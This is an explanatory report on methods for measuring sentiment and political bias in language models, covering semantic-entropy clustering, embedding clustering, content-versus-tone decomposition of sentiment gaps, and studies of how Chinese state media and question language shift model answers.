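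The gap can widen further when the task doesn't ask for an opinion. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian views, such as support for harsh punishment by the authorities. On questionnaires, every model agreed with a substantial share of authoritarian positions. The models endorsed such views much less often when responding to 1,000 realistic requests, such as one for a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics.

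The questionnaires may have exaggerated the models' attitudes, but the realistic requests also gave the models fewer opportunities to express authoritarian views. Safety training isn't an obvious explanation for the difference, because the study's one base model also expressed few such views in the realistic tasks.

### Indirect tests and implicit attitudes

Psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people report after reflection, from implicit ones, which arise automatically. If models had implicit attitudes, an indirect test might reveal some that don't show in their answers to direct questions. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examined this idea in people and models. Straattaal, or "street language", is a variety of Dutch with many words from migrant languages, such as "doekoe"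 for money.

A reaction-time test measured the implicit attitudes of 83 Dutch speakers, who pressed one of two keys to sort Straattaal words, standard Dutch words and first names. Participants were assumed to link Straattaal with migrants if they sorted faster when it shared a key with names such as Mohamed than with names such as Thomas. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, which indicates a strong link.

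In direct ratings, participants also linked Straattaal with a migration background, rating it 45 points higher than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale. But the correlation between individuals' scores on the two tests was only 0.19 and not statistically significant.

The researchers couldn't use reaction times with models, so they gave seven models a list of words and asked them to assign each word to one of two names. All seven linked Straattaal with the migrant names. On a scale from −1 to 1, their scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores correlated at 0.58 with the models' direct ratings. The correlation was higher when the prompt named the language varieties and groups (the paper gives 0.67 in one place and 0.73 in another).

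This could suggest that models, unlike people, have a single attitude that appears in both tests, but the two correlations aren't directly comparable. The human correlation is calculated across individuals, while the model correlation is calculated across different models under three instructions: to answer as a Straattaal speaker, as a non-speaker, or with no assigned perspective. Answering as a speaker weakened the link with migrants in both tests, which would help produce a correlation.

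Oldenhof and colleagues also gave 40 people the word-sorting task they had given the models. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, the participant assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other name. The researchers suspect that people noticed the pattern and sorted by category on purpose. So although the task is indirect, it may not measure an automatic reaction. It is also unclear whether models have separate automatic and reflective processes that such a test could distinguish.

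Direct ratings of how positive or negative Straattaal is are more relevant to sentiment than its link with migrants, which doesn't imply dislike. These ratings depended heavily on the assigned perspective. The gap between Straattaal and standard Dutch differed by 68 points between models answering as speakers and as non-speakers, compared with 21 points between real speakers and non-speakers. The link with migrants changed by only 13 points. The models were fairly consistent about who uses Straattaal, but their ratings of it look more like a portrayal of the assigned person than an attitude of their own.

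### Making a forced label informative

Testers can vary how they ask a question in ways that should not change a real preference. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how readily models change their views, uses three wordings of each question and presents the two positions in both orders. One wording forbids a neutral answer. Testers should also run an unforced control by asking the same question with "equal" and "it depends" among the options.

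Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance, but many repetitions are a poor use of a limited budget. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their main questions three more times, most answers stayed the same. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which varying the order of the options gave slightly more reliable results than extra repetitions at the same cost.

The results for two invented models show how much these checks can add:

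| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses Veldania over Korsia, averaged over both orders | 70% | 70% |
| Chooses Veldania when it comes first | 68% | 45% |
| Chooses Veldania when it comes last | 72% | 95% |
| Range across five wordings | 65–76% | 40–98% |
| Neutrality rate when neutral answers are allowed | 35% | 95% |
| Veldania's share of the remaining answers | 74% | 50% |

Both models choose Veldania 70% of the time when forced to pick a country. Model A keeps this preference whatever the order or wording, and it usually favours Veldania even when it can answer neutrally. When Model B has that option, it answers neutrally 95% of the time, and its other answers favour neither country overall. This last result is less certain, though, because it rests on only 50 of 1,000 answers.

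Calling Model B biased against Korsia would be misleading, but its forced choices could still cause harm. If software that uses Model B always listed Veldania last, the model would choose Veldania over Korsia 95% of the time.

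## What does grouping responses by meaning add to a sentiment score?

A sentiment label discards the content of an answer. If a model gives ten negative answers about Korsia, the labels don't show whether it made one complaint ten times or ten different complaints. If its answers about Veldania are more positive, the labels don't show whether it describes the same things more kindly or describes different things. A tester can find out by sorting the answers into meaning clusters, which are groups of answers with the same meaning but different wording, and checking the sentiment of each cluster.

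### Sorting answers by mutual entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. "Korsia is beautiful and cheap" entails "Korsia is beautiful", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two answers go into different clusters.

The sorting works as follows, in the version that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024):

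1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster. A language model acts as the judge and decides, in each direction, whether one answer entails the other.
4. If the entailment holds in both directions, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.
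5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every answer has a cluster.

The judge also receives the question, because a one-word answer such as "Paris" entails nothing by itself but means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when the question is "What is the capital of France?"

The judge that decides whether two answers mean the same thing can make mistakes. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, their judge was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Those answers were short and factual, which made them easier to compare than opinions. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a judge that is 95% accurate would get about two pairs wrong if it compared them all.

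A single mistake by the judge can change the clusters, and so can the order of the answers. Suppose the judge matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a new cluster, but if B comes first, all three end up together. In *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, Liu (2025) avoids this by having the judge compare every pair, treating its verdicts as noisy, and looking for the grouping that fits them best overall. That takes more comparisons, and the tester must first estimate how many clusters there are.

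Changing the judge may matter less. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of clustering to measure how varied a model's responses were, and got consistent results with different language models as judges. However, judges can agree because they share the same errors.

Mutual entailment can also be too strict. For a question about when a television service was launched, Farquhar and colleagues' method put "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" in separate clusters and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct accounts of what happens when ice is heated that failed the test because they gave the information in a different order. A chatbot's paragraph about a country contains many claims, so two paragraphs will hardly ever entail each other.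 With ten paragraphs about each country, a tester would probably get ten clusters every time and learn nothing from the grouping.

For long biographies, Farquhar and colleagues solved this by using a language model to break each text into single factual claims, then clustering short answers about each claim. They also relaxed the matching rule: two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. A tester could reduce each paragraph about Korsia to its main reason for praise or criticism, then cluster the reasons. The relaxed rule is riskier for sentiment, because "Korsia is beautiful but dangerous" entails both "Korsia is beautiful" and "Korsia is dangerous". It could therefore join either cluster and mix praise with criticism.

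### Measuring the spread with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread over the clusters. If *p*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster *c*, then

SE = −(the sum of *p*(*c*) × ln *p*(*c*) over every cluster)

This is the same formula as for the entropy of labels in a name-swap test, but it uses clusters instead of labels and natural logarithms instead of base 2. Multiplying the result by 1.44 converts it to bits.

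Kuhn and colleagues illustrate grouping by meaning with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty. When a service doesn't provide the model's probabilities, a tester can use the share of sampled answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this count-based version worked about as well as the one using probabilities.

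The next table applies the count-based version to ten invented answers about Korsia. In the second row, each of the five clusters has a share of 0.2, so the semantic entropy is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

| Ten answers | Entropy of the sentiment labels | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All negative, all for the same reason | 0 | 0 |
| All negative, spread evenly over five reasons | 0 | 1.61 |
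| Five positive for one reason, five negative for another | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A reader can't tell the first two rows apart by their labels, although the models behave quite differently. The model in the first row repeats one complaint, which a developer might trace to a single source or rule. In the second row, the model is negative about Korsia whatever topic it discusses.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignored meaning. But high entropy suggests a problem only when a question has one right answer. When a model is asked about Korsia, the entropy may be high just because the model knows enough to mention food, politics and mountains.

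Low entropy does not prove quality either. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at factual questions that a model answered the same way every time. In some datasets, nearly half of those answers were wrong. So a model that always gives the same reason for disliking Korsia could be consistently wrong.

Small samples make semantic entropy look lower than it is, because some clusters never appear in them. If a model gives five reasons equally often, ten answers will miss at least one of them 48% of the time, and the entropy estimated from ten answers will average 1.38 instead of 1.61. With 200 answers, the shortfall is about 0.01. A tester who collected 200 answers about Veldania and ten about Korsia could conclude that the model's answers about Veldania are more varied when they aren't. Equal sample sizes reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the shortfall is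 usually larger for the target with more clusters.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found this shortfall in practice and adapted a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. One version of the estimate is

estimated number of clusters = *k* × *n* / (*n* − *f*₁)

where *n* is the number of answers, *k* the number of clusters seen and *f*₁ the number of clusters seen only once. If ten answers fall into four clusters of sizes 4, 4, 1 and 1, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, so one cluster is probably missing. McCabe and colleagues combined this with a second estimate based on the judge's entailment probabilities, then used the result to adjust the entropy. Across five models and four sets of questions, their version was closer than the plain count to the entropy from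 100 answers in all 20 cases.

It still isn't exact. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes another method for small samples, points out that no unbiased estimator of this kind of entropy exists in general. McCabe and colleagues also note that a judge that splits answers too finely raises the entropy. The two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### Sorting answers by distance

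An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text. Texts with similar content usually get similar lists. Testers normally compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A clustering program then groups texts whose embeddings are close together. This method doesn't need a judge to compare pairs of answers, so it takes much less work for large collections.

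Embeddings tend to group texts by topic even when the texts express opposite attitudes, which is a drawback for sentiment research. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) gives the example of "Illegal immigrants are causing problems" and "Illegal immigrants are not causing problems". When the researchers instructed an embedding model to focus on the topic of each sentence, the pair's similarity was 95.9 out of 100. To address this, they instructed the model to focus on the stance as well.

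*TopicImpact* (2025) found a similar problem in customer reviews. A general-purpose embedding model produced clusters that were consistent in topic (86% to 92% on average, depending on the dataset) but did little to separate positive reviews from negative ones. A model trained to distinguish sentiment separated praise from criticism but mixed different topics together.

The embeddings may still contain the missing information. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports that about 20 directions within an ordinary embedding are enough to recover people's preferences between statements. Distances over the whole embedding may therefore obscure differences in attitude that a measure trained to detect them would pick up.

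Clustering can group responses by the names they contain instead of by meaning. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) reports that clustering texts about health-care policy produced groups that shared keywords or named entities, not arguments. A tester who clusters embedded answers about two countries, Korsia and Veldania, could get one cluster per country just because the names differ. Replacing both names with X before embedding the answers should reduce this problem.

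Clusters of responses can reflect the topic of a conversation even when the prompt asks about something else. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a forum post, fed 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek V3 and asked the model after each one what it was "feeling". The replies formed five clusters, largely according to the subject of the conversation. For example, about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and they produced a cluster of "sensual" replies.

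A simple solution is to label the answers before clustering them. *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) did this with 156,240 answers to the Political Compass Test from six models, all since superseded. It used 420 variations of the prompt, most of which included a persona such as a 65-year-old or a far-right voter. For each of the test's 62 statements, it separated the answers that agreed from those that disagreed, split them into sentences, embedded each sentence and clustered the two sides separately. The sentence nearest the centre of each cluster represented that cluster, and a language model removed clusters that gave no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition".

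Wright and colleagues found that the models' stances changed substantially with the persona, yet similar justifications recurred across models and prompts. Labels alone would have shown only the changing stances. But the method found only reasons that models repeated in nearly the same words. The researchers grouped only very similar sentences, required at least ten sentences per cluster, and discarded any cluster that contained more than half of the sentences. These rules removed 95% of the 570,000 sentences. A looser similarity limit would have kept more sentences but also merged more arguments that were different.

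### Stories from four models in 92 languages

Researchers can also use embeddings to compare the content of answers without clustering them. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) wrote five story premises about imaginary cultures, including one about a tribe that records its history in smells. They translated the premises into 92 languages and had four models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Qwen2.5) outline each story in each language, producing 1,840 outlines. They then translated the outlines back into English and embedded them.

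The four models wrote measurably different outlines from the same premises. The researchers compared the models using pseudo-F, a statistic that rises when outlines from different models differ more than outlines from the same model. It was 67.6 for the four models together, and for pairs it ranged from 28.6 for GPT and DeepSeek to 141.8 for Gemini and Qwen. The researchers then shuffled the model names 999 times to see how large a value chance could produce, and no shuffle matched the real value.

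The evidence about languages is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found significant differences among the 368 combinations of model and language (pseudo-F = 2.64), but these combinations also differ by model, so the result could be significant even if language made no difference. For three of the models, outlines in southern African languages formed a tight group close to the English ones. The researchers suggest that the models carry over patterns from English when they work in languages with little training text. Alternatively, the translation software may turn outlines in these languages into plainer, more uniform English. Zhang and colleagues argue that using the same translator for every outline makes the comparison fair. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a translator can work better for some languages than for others.

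None of these distances measures sentiment. Two outlines can be far apart because one is about a wedding and the other about a funeral, or because one is more detailed. To learn whether a model writes more gloomily in one language, the researchers would also have to score the outlines for sentiment.

### Splitting a sentiment gap into content and tone

Once every answer has both a sentiment score and a cluster, a tester can work out how much of a sentiment gap comes from what the model discusses and how much from how it discusses it.

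Suppose that 80% of a model's answers about Korsia concern war and 20% concern culture, while for Veldania the shares are reversed. Answers about war average −0.5 for both countries, and answers about culture average +0.5. (All the figures in this part are invented.) The overall averages are

Korsia: 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3

Veldania: 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.3

The gap of 0.6, which looks like a strong bias, comes entirely from how often the model discusses war and culture for each country. It writes about each subject in the same tone for both countries.

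In most real cases, both content and tone will differ. Write *w*(K, *c*) for the share of Korsia's answers in cluster *c* and *s*(K, *c*) for their average sentiment, with V for Veldania. The gap then divides exactly into two parts:

content = the sum over clusters of [*w*(V, *c*) − *w*(K, *c*)] × the average of *s*(V, *c*) and *s*(K, *c*)

tone = the sum over clusters of [*s*(V, *c*) − *s*(K, *c*)] × the average of *w*(V, *c*) and *w*(K, *c*)

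Economists divide wage gaps between groups in much the same way. Suppose the shares stay the same, but the model is now slightly harsher about Korsia on both subjects:

| Subject | Korsia: share | Korsia: sentiment | Veldania: share | Veldania: sentiment | Content part | Tone part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 80% | −0.6 | 20% | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Culture | 20% | +0.4 | 80% | +0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
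| Total | | −0.4 | | +0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Three-quarters of the 0.8 gap now comes from content and a quarter from tone. The tone part is closer to what most people mean by bias, because it is measured on the same subjects for each country. The content part may reflect either real differences between the countries or a biased choice of subject.

Answers can also differ in content with no gap in sentiment. Suppose a model describes two finance ministers, Paul and Anna, and every answer about either of them scores +0.5. For Paul, 70% of the answers praise his budgets and 30% praise his devotion to his family. For Anna, the shares are reversed. The sentiment gap is zero, and so are its content and tone parts, because both kinds of praise score the same. The tester can find the difference only by comparing the shares, which differ by 40 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern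 in their imaginary personas, where the wording was uniformly positive but the roles differed.

The split between tone and content also depends on how fine the clusters are. Suppose answers about war average −0.5 for Korsia and −0.3 for Veldania, which looks like a difference in tone. The tester then divides the war cluster into casualties, which average −0.7 for both countries, and peace talks, which average −0.1 for both. If two-thirds of Korsia's war answers concern casualties, compared with one-third of Veldania's, the entire difference of 0.2 comes from content. As clusters get finer, some will contain answers about only one country, and the tone part can't be calculated for those. A tester should therefore repeat the split with coarser and finer clusters and report how much the result changes.

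### Fixing the subjects in advance

Testers can also avoid clustering by choosing the subjects themselves. Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) did this in *BIPOLAR* for the war between Russia and Ukraine. They took 15 types of event, such as threats, protests and investigations, from a codebook that political scientists use to classify conflicts. For each type, they generated positive and negative statements, each with matching versions about Russia and Ukraine. Five models from 2023 and 2024 then rated the sentiment of each statement from 0 to 100.

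Every statement about Russia has a counterpart about Ukraine, so by design, differences in content contribute nothing to any gap in scores. The researchers define the bias in each category as the average score for Ukraine minus the average for Russia. Overall, all five models gave Ukraine higher scores, for both positive and negative statements. Llama 3 had the smallest difference, and Gemini 1.0 favoured Ukraine in almost every category.

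The categories also revealed exceptions that an overall average would hide. GPT-4, for example, favoured Russia in positive statements about fighting, yielding and investigating. But flaws in the statements may explain a few of these results. Most models rated the supposedly positive statements about investigations as negative, so those statements may have been less positive than the researchers intended.

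Matching statements aren't always equivalent. The prompt asked for the sentiment of the text, but a model that knows about the invasion may treat an attack by Russia as aggression and an attack by Ukraine as defence. The resulting difference in tone towards the same words may reflect real differences between the events they bring to mind.

Filip and colleagues also observe that the models agreed most on the categories with the least bias. This is partly automatic, because if every model's bias in a category is close to zero, the models must agree. The totals reported for each model are also hard to interpret. Filip and colleagues describe them as sums of the gaps in each category, but Mistral's total of 1,490 for negative statements would then require an average gap of 99 points across 15 categories, on a scale that ends at 100. The totals are probably sums of something else, such as gaps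 for individual statements.

Another of their measures, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the countries' whole score distributions. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores how far apart the scores are. If a model always gave Ukraine 45 and Russia 40, the divergence would be as large as if it gave them 100 and 0. The models mostly answered in multiples of five, so a small but consistent preference could look extreme by this measure.

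### Combining direction and consistency

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, propose a single score for which way a model leans in US politics and how consistently it does so. They asked 43 models survey questions about divisive issues such as abortion and immigration, repeating each prompt ten times, and coded every answer as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. The entropy in their score is calculated from these three labels, so it measures how consistent a model's positions are but does not measure differences in the reasons it gives.

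The direction is the number of pro-Democrat answers minus the number of pro-Republican ones, divided by the total. The score then shrinks this number as the answers become less consistent:

score = direction × (1 − *H* / log₂ 3)

where *H* is the entropy in bits and log₂ 3, about 1.58, is its highest possible value. (The paper's formula for *H* lacks a minus sign. Taken literally, it would reward inconsistency and allow scores above 1, so this is presumably a misprint.) Here are the scores for some possible sets of ten answers:

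| Pro-Democrat | Pro-Republican | Neutral | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show the main weakness. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, a model that argues for each party half the time gets the same score as one that is always neutral. The penalty is also severe, since a model that takes the Democratic side eight times out of ten scores only 0.29.

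Of the 43 models, 41 gave enough valid answers to be scored. Their scores averaged 0.23 and ranged from −0.39 for the largest of three Gemma 2 models to 1.00 for Claude 3 Sonnet and a model from the Shanghai AI Lab. Peng and colleagues call scores from 0 to 0.4 "center-left", a range that includes 19 of the models. The table gives reason for caution about that label, because a model in this range could take the Democratic side most of the time. Refusals also make some scores less reliable. Closed models gave valid responses only 45% of the time on average, so a score of 1.00 may be based on relatively few questions.

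A score of 1.00 also doesn't show whether a model gives one argument or many. To find out, a tester could cluster the reasons it gives for each position by meaning and report their semantic entropy next to the score. Multiplying these measures into one number would only create more ways for different models to get the same result.

### Finding the model that differs from the others

Semantic entropy can also help auditors decide which topics to examine. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit called RAVEN, which asks several models about the same topic in many different wordings, sorts the answers by mutual entailment and computes each model's semantic entropy. RAVEN flags a model on a topic only if its entropy is low, meaning its answers are unusually uniform in meaning, and those answers also disagree with the other models' answers.

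Each condition alone would raise many false alarms. Every good model consistently answers that Paris is the capital of France, and a model with varied answers will sometimes differ from its competitors by chance. Suppose auditors ask five models about Korsia's government in 30 different wordings. Four mention elections, corruption and the war in varying proportions. The fifth says 29 times that the government is a model of stability, and once that it is corrupt. Its semantic entropy is only about 0.15, and the other models never give its usual answer, so RAVEN would flag it.

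Min and colleagues audited five model families on twelve sensitive topics, with 360 prompts per model. They found repeated differences specific to one model on nine of the topics. This suggests such differences are common, at least on topics chosen for being sensitive. The researchers present the audit as an early warning, and the differences it found aren't necessarily propaganda.

A model can be flagged for several reasons other than bias. It may be the only model that has the facts right. Or it may refuse every request about Korsia in the same words, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4 and set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not provided". A bias audit would be more informative if it reported refusals separately.

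RAVEN's flags also don't show whether a model is positive or negative about a topic, so an auditor would need to add sentiment labels. For the Korsian government, the labels would show that the fifth model is unusually favourable. They might also show that a flagged difference is about something neutral, such as whether the model begins with history or geography.

Comparing a model with other models can't reveal a tilt that they all share. All five models in the *BIPOLAR* study favoured Ukraine, so comparing them would not flag that preference in any of them, whether or not it was justified. The result also depends on which models are compared. If the outputs of four models from one country all praise its government and those of a fifth criticise it, the fifth stands out. To detect a shared tilt, a tester needs a standard that doesn't come from the models, such as sentences whose facts determine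 the correct label, or human writing on the same subject.

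## Why does sentiment change with the language of the question?

Testers can also ask one model the same question in two languages. The model and its developer stay the same, so a difference in sentiment must come from something that changes with the language. The model may have learned from different texts in each language, or its later training may have worked better in one than the other. Translation may have altered the question, or the scorer may treat the two languages differently.

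Much of the research on these causes compares Chinese with English. Researchers are trying to explain differences such as the higher ratings that eight models gave authoritarian leaders in Mandarin.

### GPT-3.5 on China and the United States

Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, put 533 political questions to GPT-3.5, now long superseded, in English and in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. They took the topics from human rights reports and other documents in which the US and Chinese authorities criticise each other. A classifier then labelled each answer −1, 0 or 1 for sentiment, with these averages:

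| Language | Questions about China | Questions about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.56 | −0.33 |
| Chinese | −0.16 | −0.32 |

In the table, switching from English to Chinese raised the average for China by 0.40 and for the United States by only 0.01. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the model was more tolerant of "its own" country in each language, as if it had a national identity. The table supports only the narrower conclusion that the model was more favorable to China in Chinese. A model with two national identities should also have been harsher about the United States in Chinese than in English, and this one wasn't. The tiny change for the United States also makes it unlikely that the classifier was more generous to Chinese text in general.

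The model's Chinese and English answers often differed in their factual claims as well as their tone. Zhou and Zhang compared each pair of answers by hand and found that they agreed for 85.3% of natural science questions but only 72.6% of questions about China. In 58 of the 73 disagreements about China, the Chinese answer was more flattering. For example, when asked whether children registered as rural residents can attend city schools, the model said in Chinese that they have equal rights and in English that the registration system excludes them.

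### Following state media into the training text

Zhou and Zhang suspected that Chinese censorship had shaped the training text, but they had no way to test this. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, tried to follow the influence from state media to a model's answers in six studies:

| Study | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
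|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open training collection for state-coordinated text | Descriptive |
| 2 | Checked whether commercial models had memorised such text | Descriptive |
| 3 | Gave an open-weight model extra training on it | Experiment on the effect of training text |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Experiment on the effect of language, but not on its cause |
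| 5 | Repeated this with real users' questions | The same |
| 6 | Compared 37 countries with different levels of press freedom | Correlation |

The researchers use "state-coordinated text" to mean about 531,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for this text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages with about 189 million documents in Chinese. They counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that copying was the likely explanation.

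1.64% of the documents matched, 12 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia in a similar test. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this material.

Companies don't publish the training text of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested the models for memorized text. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases weren't easier to guess, since only 6% of them had a single possible ending in the CulturaX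 dataset, compared with 44% of the other phrases. The training data therefore very probably included this text or copies of it.

### Adding the text to an open model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. They further trained three copies on up to 64,000 documents each. The first copy was trained on scripted news, the second on unscripted news from state-controlled papers (matched for broad topic, year and length), and the third on other Chinese web text. All three then received the same instruction tuning in English.

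GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 Chinese questions about China with those of a model given only the instruction tuning. The copy retrained on just 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less strongly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on other web text answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

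This is the best causal evidence in the paper, because the researchers chose the text themselves and kept the rest of the training the same. The result also held for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It carried over most to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and less to English. Training text in one language can therefore produce the kind of gap between languages that Zhou and Zhang observed.

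The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, because the extra documents came at the end of training, and later examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones. The researchers had also removed documents that resembled state-coordinated articles from the set of ordinary web text. The result for that set may therefore mean that some of the favourability comes from what people in China commonly write, or from censorship deleting criticism, rather than from government scripts.

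### The same question to commercial models

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English. They translated each answer into the other language so that raters could compare both answers in a single language without knowing which was the original. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, then chose the answer that was more positive about the country, leader or institution the question concerned. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

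Language could still have made a difference outside China despite that 52.8%, because most raters preferred the Chinese answer for some of these questions and the English one for others. In a larger test with language models as judges, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when they answered in Chinese, which may explain the split.

In the same test, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For both companies, this happened more often with the larger model. The fifth study found a difference in the same direction using 952 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

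### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media cause the gap in Chinese, other countries that control their media should show one too. Waight and colleagues picked 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Sweden. For each country, they asked four models roughly 134 questions about its leaders, its institutions and the country itself, in both the national language and English. A language model judged which of the two answers was more favourable.

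The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour it. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

The link with press freedom is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries without a free press differ from Sweden in many other ways. They may have less text online, for example, or more patriotic writers. The link generally disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so these languages don't make models warmer about everything. The original pattern held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, except for one model in the Chinese version, so unusually hostile English text about these countries can't be the whole explanation.

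The researchers have since repeated the audit on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with about 135 questions per country. The project's page, *Cross-National Audit*, reports the same relationship. The new audit excludes questions that a model refused in either language, so refusals could distort the results far more for DeepSeek V4 Pro (33.6% refused) than for GPT-5.5 (2.5%).

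### One language in two scripts

Chinese and English differ in grammar, vocabulary and the share of training text they make up. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided much of this variation by comparing Simplified with Traditional Chinese. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. "Tell me about Xi Jinping" has the same words and grammar in both scripts, but many of the characters have different computer codes, so a model can associate each script with different sources.

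The researchers asked seven models from 2024 about 1,147 sensitive subjects, ten times each in both scripts. The subjects included 582 keywords censored in China and the names of 500 political prisoners. As a control, they asked about 491 neutral nouns. A difference between the scripts that also appears for neutral nouns is unlikely to come from censorship.

The researchers compared refusals, sentiment and similarity to censored text. They measured how opinionated each answer was by adding together its positive and negative sentiment scores. To measure similarity, they trained a classifier to tell articles in Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier also separated Chinese state media from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* with 91% accuracy.

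| Difference between the scripts | Models with a significant difference on sensitive subjects | Of these, models without one on neutral nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals more common in one script | 6 of 7 | 5 |
| Traditional answers more opinionated | 4 of 7 | 2 |
| Simplified answers more like censored text | 4 of 7 | 3 |

The refusals are weak evidence of censorship, because Ahmed and colleagues counted a difference in either direction. Most of the seven models refused more often in Traditional Chinese, and together they refused 9,835 times in Traditional and 7,850 times in Simplified. Censored training text would more naturally raise refusals in Simplified. Uneven safety training could explain the difference just as well.

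The similarity scores are more persuasive for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, which showed no significant difference on neutral nouns. But the two Claude models showed the reverse of what the researchers expected. The classifier labelled a substantial share of their answers in Traditional Chinese as censored, and almost none of their answers in Simplified Chinese.

Sentiment towards particular subjects fits the censorship explanation better than the overall scores do. In every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers about subjects that support the Communist Party were more positive in Simplified Chinese, and answers about dissidents were more positive in Traditional Chinese. The language of the answer matters as well as the language of the question, since six of the seven models still wrote more opinionated answers in Traditional when asked in English to answer in one script or the other.

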